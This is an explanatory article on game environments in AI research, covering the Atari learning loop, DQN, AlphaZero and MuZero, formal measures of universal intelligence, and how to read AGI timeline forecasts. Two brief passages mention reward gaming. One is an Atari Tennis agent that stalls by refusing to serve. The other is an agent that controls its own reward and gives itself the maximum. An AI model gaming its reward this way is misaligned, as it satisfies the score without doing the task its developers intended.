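# Game Environments as a Route to General AI, and Forecasts of When AGI Could Arrive

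## What game environments, AGI and timeline forecasts are

A game environment is a program that shows a player a situation, accepts a move and works out what happens next. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have written programs to play games since the 1950s, first chess and checkers and later video games, partly to build more intelligent software and partly to measure how intelligent it is. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that matches humans at most or all cognitive tasks, whereas a chess program matches them at only one. A timeline is a forecaster's estimate of when AGI, or a milestone on the way to it, will arrive.

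The two subjects developed together. Demis Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. They began with games because, as he explained in a Stanford conversation published by McDowell (2026), games are self-contained and have clear objective functions, so a program can measure whether it is improving. Forecasters also came to use game results to judge progress. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) recounts that DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, in 2016, when specialists had expected grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away. One of the AGI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus includes an Atari game among its criteria. Both subjects also depend on transfer, which means that getting better at one kind of task makes a system better at another. Game results should change the forecast dates for AGI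 if skill at games carries over to the open world, but without that transfer, machines could win every game and the dates could stay the same.

### One step of a game

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced the software used for much of the early work on games such as Pong. The software wraps an emulator of the Atari 2600 console and turns every game into the same kind of problem. The agent (the system that plays) receives the screen, a grid of 160 by 210 pixels, and sends back a joystick movement. The reward is typically the change in score from one frame to the next. An episode runs from the reset to the end of the game, which in Pong comes when one side reaches 21 points.

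Suppose the ball is coming towards the agent's bat and the bat is too low. The state is everything the emulator is tracking at that moment, such as the positions, the speeds and the score, but the agent gets only the picture. The agent picks an action, such as "up". The emulator then shifts the bat, advances the ball, moves the built-in opponent and draws a new screen, which shows the next state. Nobody has missed, so the reward is 0, and the loop begins again. Perhaps sixty steps later the ball slips past the opponent, and the reward for that step is +1. If the ball had slipped past the agent instead, the reward would have been −1.

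Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error in this loop, so that actions which lead to higher reward become more likely. The trouble is that the +1 arrives long after the movement that earned it, sometimes thousands of steps after. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this in what is now the textbook way. Their agent, a neural network with the name DQN, aims at the *return*, which is the reward now plus all later rewards, each shrunk by a factor γ for every step of delay:

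R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.99, for example, a point that lies a hundred steps ahead counts for about 0.37 today. The network learns a number Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a, namely the best return the agent can expect if it takes that action now. These numbers have to fit together from one step to the next:

Q(s, a) = the expected value of r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next situation and a′ ranges over the actions available in it. In training, the network produces an estimate for "up", the game supplies the actual reward and the next screen, and the algorithm moves the estimate slightly towards the right-hand side. After millions of these updates, the value of a point has spread back from the moment of scoring to the moves that set it up.

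At first the agent has learned nothing, so it moves at random. Mnih and colleagues lowered the share of random moves from 100% to 10% over the first million of ten million frames. They also fed the network the last four frames together, since a single frame cannot show which way a ball is moving. The same design, given no hints about any particular game, beat earlier methods on six of seven games and an expert human on three. Hassabis remembers that before these results, the system lost at Pong 21–0 for what felt like six months, though he allows that it may have been two.

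A reward is only a proxy for playing well. In the Atari game Tennis, an agent can play forever by refusing to serve, which the Arcade Learning Environment is designed to prevent. During training, Mnih and colleagues counted every gain of any size as +1 so that the same settings would work for all seven games. They acknowledged that an agent trained this way cannot distinguish a large reward from a small one.

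Pong has a built-in opponent, but an agent learning a board game needs one, and the easiest to supply is the agent itself. In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents get harder as it improves. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s, reached a superhuman level this way. Self-play worked less well in chess, Go and checkers, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice push play into positions that a learner would not otherwise try. AlphaGo and its successors proved that belief wrong. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) describes how AlphaGo first learned plausible moves from the games of human experts and then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself. The later AlphaZero started from the rules alone and mastered chess within hours. Agents can play so many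 games because a game need not run at human speed and one agent can play thousands of copies of the game at once, as *Using Unity to Help Solve Intelligence* (Carter, Sanchez and colleagues, 2020) explains about DeepMind's own set-up.

In many recent tests, the player in the same loop is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with two of these models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which testers have placed in unfamiliar games without written instructions. A frontier model takes in text and images and outputs text. It can't operate a game's controls directly, so it needs software to connect it to the game. This software, called a harness or scaffold, calls the model repeatedly, keeps track of what has happened and carries out the actions, without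 changing the model itself.

*DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark about making discoveries in games, includes a very simple harness. The harness sends the model a task description and the opening state. The model replies with one legal action, then the harness applies it and appends the new state to the conversation, repeating until the game ends. The benchmark also runs models inside full agent products such as Claude Code and Codex, which add their own tools and workflows.

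The harness seems to matter a good deal. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) compares ten models on four games with and without two aids, one for reading the screen and one for remembering earlier play. Help with reading the screen improved results in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Memory helped greatly in Candy Crush, where the effects of a move show up late, and the largest gains came from using both aids. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows theoretically that a model that can carry out every step of a harness may still be unable to do the whole computation by itself. Hosting can also interfere. In *DiG-bench*, GPT-5.5 lost part of its record of play because the cloud service offered a window of 272,000 tokens (fragments of text), while the model itself has a window of a million. A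 game score therefore measures a model and its harness together, so two quite different scores for the same model can both be correct.

### Games as a test and games as a route

People who say that games matter for AGI may mean that games are a test, where a high score shows that a machine is generally intelligent, or that they are a route, where a machine becomes generally intelligent by playing. The same people often believe both, which is probably why the two claims are so easily confused.

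*AI GameStore* (2026) argues that a machine that excelled across all conceivable human games would show human-like general intelligence. It reasons that people design games and pass them on to prepare themselves for a changing world, so the full range of games should contain, in concentrated form, the skills that world demands. This premise also treats games as a route to intelligence, though for humans rather than machines. Carter and colleagues give a more modest reason for testing machines on games, which is that a game has a clear measure of success on which machines and people can be compared.

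Either claim can hold without the other. A model trained on internet text and never on a game might do well in a hundred unfamiliar games because it is general. The games would then measure its general ability without having produced it. In McDowell's transcript, Hassabis says that probably the only scientific surprise of the past fifteen years was that a system could learn language just from the internet, without having to act in the world or in a simulation. That counts against games as a necessary route to general ability, though they may still be a useful one. Hassabis also suspects that language models get some of their grounding in reality through reinforcement learning, from the yes-or-no verdicts of human testers.

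Chess is a poor test of general intelligence, but it could still help a system develop it. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using brute-force search and rules of thumb that experts had written by hand. Hassabis, then a student, was more impressed by Kasparov, who could compete with the machine on roughly equal terms and could also speak five languages and drive a car. Kasparov was far more general than Deep Blue, although their chess results were close. Another system might still learn a way of planning from chess that it can use elsewhere. Chess would then have worked as a route to general AI, even though the system's chess rating wouldn't show it.

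AlphaGo only ever played Go, but its makers took its method to other fields. In that method, a neural network proposes promising moves and a search examines them. Hassabis traces AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements, back to this work. He is not a neutral source, but the record is decent evidence that work on games produced ideas of wider use. It is much weaker evidence that a system becomes general by playing games, because people transferred the method. Luo and colleagues distinguish between reusing a learning procedure and reusing a trained network, and they treat strong play in one game and transfer to another as separate achievements.

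### What counts as AGI

The gap between "most" and "all" in "most or all cognitive tasks" is wide, and both standards have been used within one company. When Google DeepMind published a paper on AGI safety, Google (2025) described AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at *most* cognitive tasks. Hassabis's definition requires this for *all* cognitive tasks. He gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind in August 2026 to become its chair and the chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet, according to AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026).

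Hassabis means this literally. At Davos in January 2026, he said that the system would have to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity, or found a new genre of art, as Picasso did. Solving a hard equation would not be enough. The system would also need the kind of physical intelligence that athletes have. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes these remarks at length. Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry's claims, shares this definition, so the two can argue about when AGI will arrive while meaning the same thing by it.

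Hassabis's definition of AGI also requires consistency. In Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*, he describes current systems as "jagged" because they can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still slip on elementary maths when a question is worded in a certain way. In the same talk he named other gaps, including that developers freeze a model after training, so it does not keep learning from experience. A jagged system might already meet, or nearly meet, a "most tasks" definition, but it fails Hassabis's. The DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI that he helps to direct, adopted the strict wording of the definition at its launch. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that fellow director Shane Legg thought it premature to declare AGI achieved.

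A strict definition is hard for forecasters to use because nobody can tick off "all human cognitive capabilities" on a list. Hassabis has proposed a more checkable standard, the Einstein Test, which *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes. A system is trained only on what people knew up to 1911, and the test is whether it arrives at general relativity unaided, as Einstein did in 1915. The idea is clever, but the testers would have to keep every trace of later physics out of the training material, and a system that passed might still be very bad at other tasks, such as running a kitchen.

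Every forecast has to leave out part of what people mean by AGI so that its question can be answered. The AI Impacts surveys ask about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, an expert panel compares AI with skilled professionals, and Metaculus lists particular feats. A forecaster could give a different date for each without contradiction.

### How to read a timeline

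Since nobody knows the date, a careful forecast spreads its probability over many years. Forecasters usually show this as a cumulative probability, which is the chance that the milestone has happened by the end of a given year. The figures here are invented for an imaginary forecaster writing in late 2026.

| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived | Name for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 10% date |
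| 2031 | 30% | |
| 2035 | 50% | median date |
| 2045 | 75% | |
| 2070 | 90% | 90% date |

Her median date is 2035, which means she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then and a 50% chance of arriving later. She is not predicting that it will arrive in 2035 itself. Subtracting one row from the next shows that she gives it a 20% chance of arriving in the four years from 2032 to 2035.

Her distribution is lopsided, with seven years between the 10% date and the median and thirty-five between the median and the 90% date, because AGI cannot arrive in the past but delays have no upper limit. The median is therefore not the most likely time. She puts the most weight on 2029 to 2031, at nearly seven percentage points a year, compared with five in the years up to the median and less than one after 2045. Another forecaster might have the same median with a 10% date of 2033 and a 90% date of 2038.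 The two would appear to agree in a headline, but only she would see much reason to be ready by 2028.

If AGI did arrive in 2029, she would not simply have been wrong, because she had given that possibility real weight. One outcome is poor evidence about the quality of a probabilistic forecast. A long run of outcomes is better evidence, because if her forecasts are good, things to which she gives a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten.

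The table stops at 90% in 2070, and the remaining 10% covers all later dates and the possibility that AGI never arrives. Some forecasts exclude "never" by asking when AGI will arrive if it arrives at all, which makes the median earlier. If her remaining 10% all stood for "never", the conditional median would be the year her original curve reaches 45%, or about 2034, which is one year before her unconditional median. For someone who puts 40% on "never", it would be the year their curve reaches 30%, which could be decades before their unconditional median. Many public statements are less precise. When someone says "five to ten years" without giving a probability, a listener can't tell whether they mean a 50% chance that AGI arrives in that range or a nearly 100% chance.

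## The theoretical case for games as a test of general intelligence

Anyone who uses games to test general intelligence has to choose the games and decide how much each one counts. Chess alone is not enough, because Deep Blue could play it and nothing else. A large collection of games is better, but people can always invent more, and an agent may be excellent at some and bad at others. Most of the theory is about how to combine such uneven results into one score.

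### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter gave the best-known answer in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They went through psychologists' definitions of intelligence, looked for what these had in common and arrived at one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Then they wrote the sentence as a formula:

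Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summed over all environments μ in the set E

Υ is the intelligence score. The agent, π, can be anything that takes in the history so far and picks an action. An environment, μ, produces the observations and rewards, as the emulator does in Pong. The set E contains every environment a computer could simulate, so it includes all computer games and, if the laws of physics are computable, a simulation of the real world.

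V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. DQN's return shrinks later rewards by a factor γ, but Legg and Hutter did not want their definition to depend on a hand-picked number. An agent with γ at 0.95 hardly plans beyond 20 steps, and any such limit is too short for some task that requires planning further ahead. They include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so they need no discount.

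K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop prints it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. An environment's weight is 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves it. The weights must be unequal because nobody can spread weight evenly over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour short programs because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58.

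Deep Blue scores poorly on this measure. Its V is very high in chess, but chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue gains almost nothing in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very crude learner that keeps a table of its observations, actions and rewards, and takes the action that looks best nine times out of ten. That learner would play chess badly, but it can pick up simple regularities in a vast number of environments.

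Nobody can compute the sum exactly. It has infinitely many terms, and there is no general way to compute K even for a single environment. Suppose a programmer has written a 400-bit program for a game. To show that K is 400, she would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those will still be running after a billion steps. No general method can tell which programs will eventually stop (the halting problem), so she may find a shorter program and lower her estimate, but in general she can't be sure she has found the shortest. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but never determine it exactly. Legg and Hutter accepted this from the start. They offered their formula as a definition and left a workable test for later.

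### From a definition to a test

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, took up that job. They replaced the shortest possible program with whatever description of the game the tester has, and added the time the game takes to run:

K(μ) = l(μ) + log τ(μ)

Here l is the length of the description and τ is the expected computing time for one episode, both of which a tester can measure. With logarithms to base 2, a game that takes twice as long to run gets half the weight.

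The original formula also ignores how long the agent takes to think. A machine that needed a thousand years for each move would score the same as one that made identical moves instantly. Schaul and colleagues therefore give the agent a time budget for each game, which it divides between a learning phase and an evaluation phase. Points scored while learning don't count. When the agent chooses to start the evaluation, the game resets and it can't return to learning. Its result is normally its average score over the episodes it then completes. Using the total instead could let an agent pile up points by rushing through thousands of careless games, and using the improvement from early games to late ones could let it cheat by playing badly at first.

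The games are written in a game description language, in which a short text sets out the rules and an interpreter makes the text playable. The tester draws texts at random, with probability proportional to 2^(−K), and takes an unweighted average of the agent's results. Simple games need no extra weight because they are already drawn more often. The tester can stop at any point, and the estimate improves the longer the test runs.

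Schaul and colleagues restrict the test to games largely because games run fast and have clear scores that can distinguish even between weak players of slightly different ability. One worry is that most randomly drawn games will be either impossible to win or trivially easy. They answer that every agent fails at the first kind and every minimally competent agent solves the second, so the ranking still depends on the other games. That seems right, though the test may spend much of its time on games that don't help rank the agents.

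### How the weights decide the ranking

In an example with two games, the simpler one has K = 2 and a weight of 1/4, and the more complex one has K = 5 and a weight of 1/32. A specialist plays the simpler game perfectly but can't play the other at all, while a generalist scores 0.6 on both.

| Agent | Simple game | Complex game | Score with weights 2^(−K) | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
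| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.60 |

The choice of weights decides which agent counts as more intelligent, although both agents play exactly as before. In this example, the specialist scores higher whenever the simple game carries more than 60% of the total weight. It therefore wins under the universal weights, which give that game 89%, and loses under equal weights.

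Schaul and colleagues expected the objection that easy games count for too much. They reply that an agent which can't manage simple things isn't very general, like the clichéd maths genius who can't tie his shoes. They add that complex games far outnumber simple ones, so their combined weight is substantial. The example partly supports this, since the generalist moves ahead by 0.26 to 0.25 if there are six games with K = 5 and the specialist scores 0 on all of them. But the weights in the universal sum add up to no more than 1, so beyond some program length all the remaining games together hardly count, however many there are. A modern video game with a very long program is presumably well past that length.

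*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. Legg and Hutter had conceded that the razor can fail in a particular case. In one example, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and hands over each one if the player says "yes", but shoots the player for saying "yes" to the thirteenth. They still consider "yes" the intelligent answer there, given what the player knew, and they chose their weights so that the razor works on average. That choice allows for occasional failures, but it doesn't show that the environments that matter to people are the ones with short programs.

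### Games that people make, and skill that agents acquire

*AI GameStore* defines the "Multiverse of Human Games" as every game that people could design and others could enjoy, weighted by how likely people are to create and spread it. A universal distribution would put most of its weight on games that nobody would ever build or want to play. The Multiverse gives those games almost no weight, leaving a good deal for games like chess.

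Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans would score well on their universal measure of intelligence compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. *AI GameStore* instead measures machines against humans, setting the median human score in each game at 100. A machine with great abilities very unlike a human's could therefore score badly on *AI GameStore* and well on the universal measure.

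The case for these weights assumes that people make games to prepare themselves for the world. *AI GameStore* cites research that many species learn through play and that gameplay is associated with better attention and spatial reasoning. This evidence makes the premise plausible, but people also spread games because they are fun, and fun is an imperfect guide to how much intelligence a game takes. The practical version is narrower than the theory because it covers only casual digital games, as the paper acknowledges. The paper selected 100 games from an initial 7,500 on Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam, requiring high ratings and at least 10,000 reviews. It also preferred games that a player can try within minutes and that need little specialist knowledge, which counted against poker.

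Even when games are weighted equally, the type of average affects the overall score. *AI GameStore*, on which the best frontier models scored under a tenth of the human level, uses a geometric mean and raises any score below 1 to 1. If a perfect score in the two-game example equals the human median of 100, the specialist gets 10 and the generalist 60, whereas an arithmetic mean would give them 50 and 60.

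A tester can also pick a varied set of games without defining a formal distribution. In *General Video Game Playing as a Benchmark for Human-Competitive AI*, Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015) proposed a contest on existing video games whose titles the organisers would not announce in advance. Programmers couldn't prepare tricks for particular games, so a narrow solution would be much harder. The program would receive only the picture and sound, and would act through simulated human controls. It would reach human level if its average ranking across the games beat half of the human players. Lehman and Miikkulainen suggested starting with easier contests, perhaps with games for young children. They warned against simplifying too much, because researchers had once believed that human-level chess would require human-level AI, but brute force was enough.

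All these tests score how well an agent plays. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far it has to generalise. Suppose two agents with the same prior knowledge both reach a score of 0.6 in an unfamiliar game, one after playing it ten times and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent.

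Legg and Hutter's formula captures part of this, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards, but it doesn't correct for prior knowledge. When critics raise the example of an impossibly large look-up table that contains a good answer for every situation, Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care how a machine works as long as it succeeds in a huge range of environments. By Chollet's definition, the table would have little intelligence, because all its skill was built in. Legg and Hutter's answer is reasonable for someone who wants to know what a machine can do, but Chollet's definition is more useful for predicting how it will cope with something its makers did not foresee. A time limit, as in the 2011 test and *AI GameStore*, only partly measures this, because it does not account for what an agent learned before the test began.

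### Reward as a route to general intelligence

The theory so far treats games as a test of general intelligence, but the best-known argument for games as a route to it comes from *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). In the paper's example, a squirrel trying to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the places and bluff other squirrels that might steal them. Because the squirrel's surroundings are so complicated, this one simple goal requires perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence. The paper generalises this into the hypothesis that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward in an environment. The choice of reward may hardly matter, since even an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects might need to understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually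 set up a pebble-collecting company.

"Reward Is Enough" also conjectures that a powerful reinforcement learning agent would develop general intelligence in practice if its environment were rich enough. Much of the paper's evidence comes from games, especially AlphaZero, which learned openings, tactics and endgames from a reward for winning alone. But the paper calls Go a simple environment and predicts that general intelligence will come from environments closer in complexity to the natural world. If that is right, more training on Go would not produce AGI, but training in a game as rich as the natural world might.

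TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and complains that the paper repeats its claim instead of offering specific evidence. The charge of vagueness has some merit, because if "rich" means that success requires all the abilities of intelligence, any agent that succeeds will have them by definition. The conjecture that agents can learn these abilities in rich environments is less empty, because they might fail or need far too much experience. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee success, and accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments. They reply that an agent can learn from more than the reward alone, for instance by predicting its next observation or by watching other agents.

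Other critics doubt that one number can represent everything an agent should care about. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a journal reply, contrasts scalar rewards, which are single numbers, with vector rewards, which keep a separate number for each objective. A kitchen robot might receive one number for cleanliness and another for the safety of the children, so that a high score for cleanliness could not offset an injury to a child. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2022) applies the objection to AGI that acts as people want. Silver and colleagues had already noted that a single number can combine several weighted objectives, but somebody still has to choose the weights. The objection is probably stronger against a claim about safe AGI than against a claim about capable AGI.

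Silver and colleagues also argued that training on human data could not be enough to produce a general-purpose intelligence, because imitation may stop at what people can already do. The later success of language models does not refute their hypothesis that maximizing reward is enough to produce intelligence, since the hypothesis does not claim that reward is necessary.

### The choice of reference machine

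K depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine, Legg and Hutter's term for the idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. But K is in an exponent, so a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. Game description languages have the same problem. Tic-tac-toe takes two pages in the language of Stanford's general game playing competition and six lines in Ludi, a language made for board games. A test that favours games with shorter descriptions would therefore sample tic-tac-toe far more often if it used Ludi.

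Legg and Hutter admitted that a change of machine can alter the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large the effect can be. They consider AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the formula. One can construct an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever after AIXI's first action, whatever it is, and a reward of 1 forever after any other first action. With a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999. On a suitable machine, even an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

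Nobody would choose such a machine in good faith, and Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. One proposal was to rank machines by how easily they simulate each other, but the required ranking does not exist. Another is to require that the machine be easy to simulate on some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Schaul and colleagues propose several competitions in languages with different biases, which is probably the best answer available. If an agent does well in all of them, the result doesn't depend on one language, though it is no longer a universal measure.

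### Clear scores and rules that change

Most real situations lack the clear score that a game provides. Legg and Hutter respond to this problem by describing reward as an interpretation of the state of the world. Humans make this interpretation internally, as when someone feels pain on touching something hot. Legg and Hutter place it in the environment because an agent that controlled its own reward could give itself the maximum. Silver and colleagues add that people can supply the reward through feedback, even for goals they can't define in advance. Lehman and Miikkulainen propose eventually hiding the score, so that the program has to work out what counts as progress. These replies show that situations without an obvious score can fit the framework, but they don't show whether an agent trained on clear scores would cope with such situations.

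*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024) objects to fixed rules in games used to test for AGI. Economists use the term "Knightian uncertainty" when there is no basis for calculating a probability. Dice don't create it, because the player knows the odds, and neither does an unfamiliar game with stable rules, because the player can learn the game with enough practice. Samothrakis and colleagues define a game of Knightian uncertainty as one in which the rules, the rewards and even the available actions and observations can change abruptly at any point. In their chess example, the rook suddenly starts to move like a bishop, so what the agent has learned about good positions no longer applies.

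One proposed benchmark would start an agent on ordinary chess, move it to variants such as Chess960, which shuffles the starting position, and then give it poker and backgammon with perhaps five to ten demonstration games. To show why this would be hard, the paper describes an experiment in which standard statistical models were trained on a pattern with a gap in the data. The error was about 0.01 outside the gap, but inside it, where according to the paper a person would fill in the pattern easily, the error was 0.42 for one model and 0.29 for another. These were small models on a toy problem, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models.

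Part of their complaint is that general game playing competitions let agents use a model of each new game, which solves much of the problem for them. This does not apply to the 2011 and 2015 proposals, which make the agent learn from play. Legg and Hutter's formula can also accommodate the rook, because a computer can still simulate chess in which the rook changes on move 20, so that game belongs to E. Silver and colleagues explicitly allow environments that change over time. Legg and Hutter use altered chess rules to illustrate general intelligence, noting that Kasparov would still be formidable while Deep Blue would be useless without human help. But the altered game will usually need a longer description than ordinary chess, so it gets less weight, and every further surprise reduces the weight again. Someone who thinks coping with surprises is central to intelligence would want these games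 to count for more.

The 2011 test has a more specific weakness. If a rule change is part of the game, the agent can discover it in the learning phase and be ready for it in the evaluation. To prevent this, testers would have to change the rules after the agent has switched to the evaluation phase, which would be easy. Samothrakis and colleagues report no results from their proposed benchmark, and a machine's low score on it would be difficult to interpret until people have taken the same test. A person who knew only chess might also struggle to learn poker from ten demonstrations without an explanation of the rules.

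## Training experiments in single games and fixed sets of games

Between about 2013 and 2023, researchers, mostly at DeepMind and OpenAI, tested learning from reward on a series of games. Their papers often use the word "general", sometimes for an algorithm and sometimes for an agent. A general algorithm can learn many games, starting from scratch on each, while a general agent could also play games it had never trained on. The experiments gave good evidence that the algorithms were general, but very little that the agents were.

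### Learning values from the screen

DQN uses the screen and the score to learn how much return to expect from each joystick action. Training a neural network this way is unstable, because successive frames are nearly identical and the agent's own actions affect which frames it sees. If moving left currently looks best, the agent mostly moves left, so most of the new training data comes from the left of the screen and the network can get stuck. Mnih and colleagues therefore stored the last million frames and trained the network on random samples of them. Experience replay, as this technique is called, also lets the agent learn from the same moment many times.

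The 2013 agent outscored a human expert in some games but not in others. In Pong it averaged 20 points to the expert's −3, and in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, it averaged 168 to the expert's 31. In the submarine game Seaquest, it scored 1,705 to the expert's 28,010. Mnih and colleagues thought that the games with the weakest results needed long-term strategies. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported that DeepMind later tried DQN on 49 games, and that it reached over 75% of a professional tester's level in more than half of them. In Breakout, DQN learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks and knocked them out.

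Kumaran and Hassabis called DQN the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent". The network's design and training settings stayed the same across the games, but a fresh network learned each game, so the one that had mastered Breakout had no training on Pong. Part of DQN's success also came from a design that suits Atari screens. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Machado and colleagues, 2015) built the same assumptions about the screen into much simpler linear features, and the resulting agent was competitive with DQN.

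Agents played some Atari games poorly for years. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need hundreds of correct actions before it sees any reward, so it learns almost nothing from random moves. In Skiing, the only reward comes at the end of the run and depends on the total time, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate. The agent has to connect a gate it missed early on to a worse result much later. A reward a thousand steps away keeps only about 0.00004 of its value when the discount factor γ is 0.99. It keeps about 0.9 when γ is 0.9999, but that setting makes learning unstable in many other games.

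Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, let the agent choose. Agent57 learns 32 ways of playing at once, each with its own γ and its own weight β on curiosity:

total reward = game reward + β · novelty reward

The novelty reward is higher for situations that the agent has rarely seen, so the agent has something to learn from before it scores its first point. A controller tries the 32 options, keeps track of their recent scores and favours the ones that do best in the current game. In Skiing, it quickly settles on a high γ.

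Agent57 was the first agent of its kind to beat the standard human benchmark in all 57 games of the usual Atari set. Earlier agents had done so in 51 or 52. DeepMind's MuZero had a higher average score, however, at 5,662% to Agent57's 4,766%, on a scale where random play is 0% and the human benchmark is 100%. MuZero scored 27,469% in Beam Rider but did no better than random play in Venture. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore also calculated averages with each game's score capped at 100%, which gave Agent57 100% and MuZero 90%. The capped average is surely the better measure of generality, since it gives no credit for extra points in a game the agent has already mastered.

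### Search guided by a trained network

DQN chooses each action directly from the screen, without looking ahead. In chess or Go, a player who never looks ahead loses to one who does, but there are too many continuations to examine them all. AlphaGo and AlphaZero use neural networks to select which ones to examine. For any position, AlphaZero's network outputs a probability P for each move, which estimates how promising the move is, and a value, which estimates the final result.

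The search then explores a tree of possible continuations. At each position in the tree it follows the move with the highest total of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value so far after that move, N counts the visits to the position, n counts the visits to the move, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as visits to the move increase. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program passes that estimate back up the tree to update the averages.

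Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. The search tries A first, finds that the opponent's replies lead to poor positions, and turns to B. After 800 look-aheads, it has spent 200 on A, 500 on B and 100 on other moves. AlphaZero will probably play B. In training, the program then adjusts the network so that next time it gives B a probability closer to 500/800, or 62.5%. Once the game is over, the program also adjusts the network's value estimate towards the actual result. The search plays better than the network alone, so the network always has a stronger player to imitate, and each improvement in the network makes the next search better.

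AlphaZero's network makes its search very selective. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm (2017)* reports that AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's roughly 70 million. DeepMind used the same architecture for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each, and a network trained on chess can't play Go. The method also needs the exact rules to compute which position follows from each move, and an agent seldom has anything like them outside games.

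### Planning with a learned model

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, an agent that does not need the game's rules during search. Instead, it learns a world model, which predicts how an environment will change in response to actions. One part of the network turns the screen or board into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Another part takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. The network also predicts good moves and a value from each hidden state, as AlphaZero's does from a real position. The search is much like AlphaZero's, but it runs on predicted hidden states.

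To train its model, MuZero takes a stretch of real play, feeds the same actions into the model and corrects the model's predictions of rewards, values and moves. The hidden state only has to contain what is useful for planning, so it need not resemble the screen, and the agent can develop its own version of the rules. MuZero set a new standard in Atari and stayed superhuman in chess, shogi and Go. One method now worked for both kinds of game, though it failed in the Atari game Venture.

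The Dreamer agents practise in a world model, which is trained on recorded play to predict the next states and rewards. The agent first plays the real game to collect this data. It then practises in the model, starting from recorded moments, and uses the predicted results to improve its behaviour. It returns to the real game with the improved behaviour and collects new data. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) applied the third version, DreamerV3, to more than 150 tasks without changing its settings.

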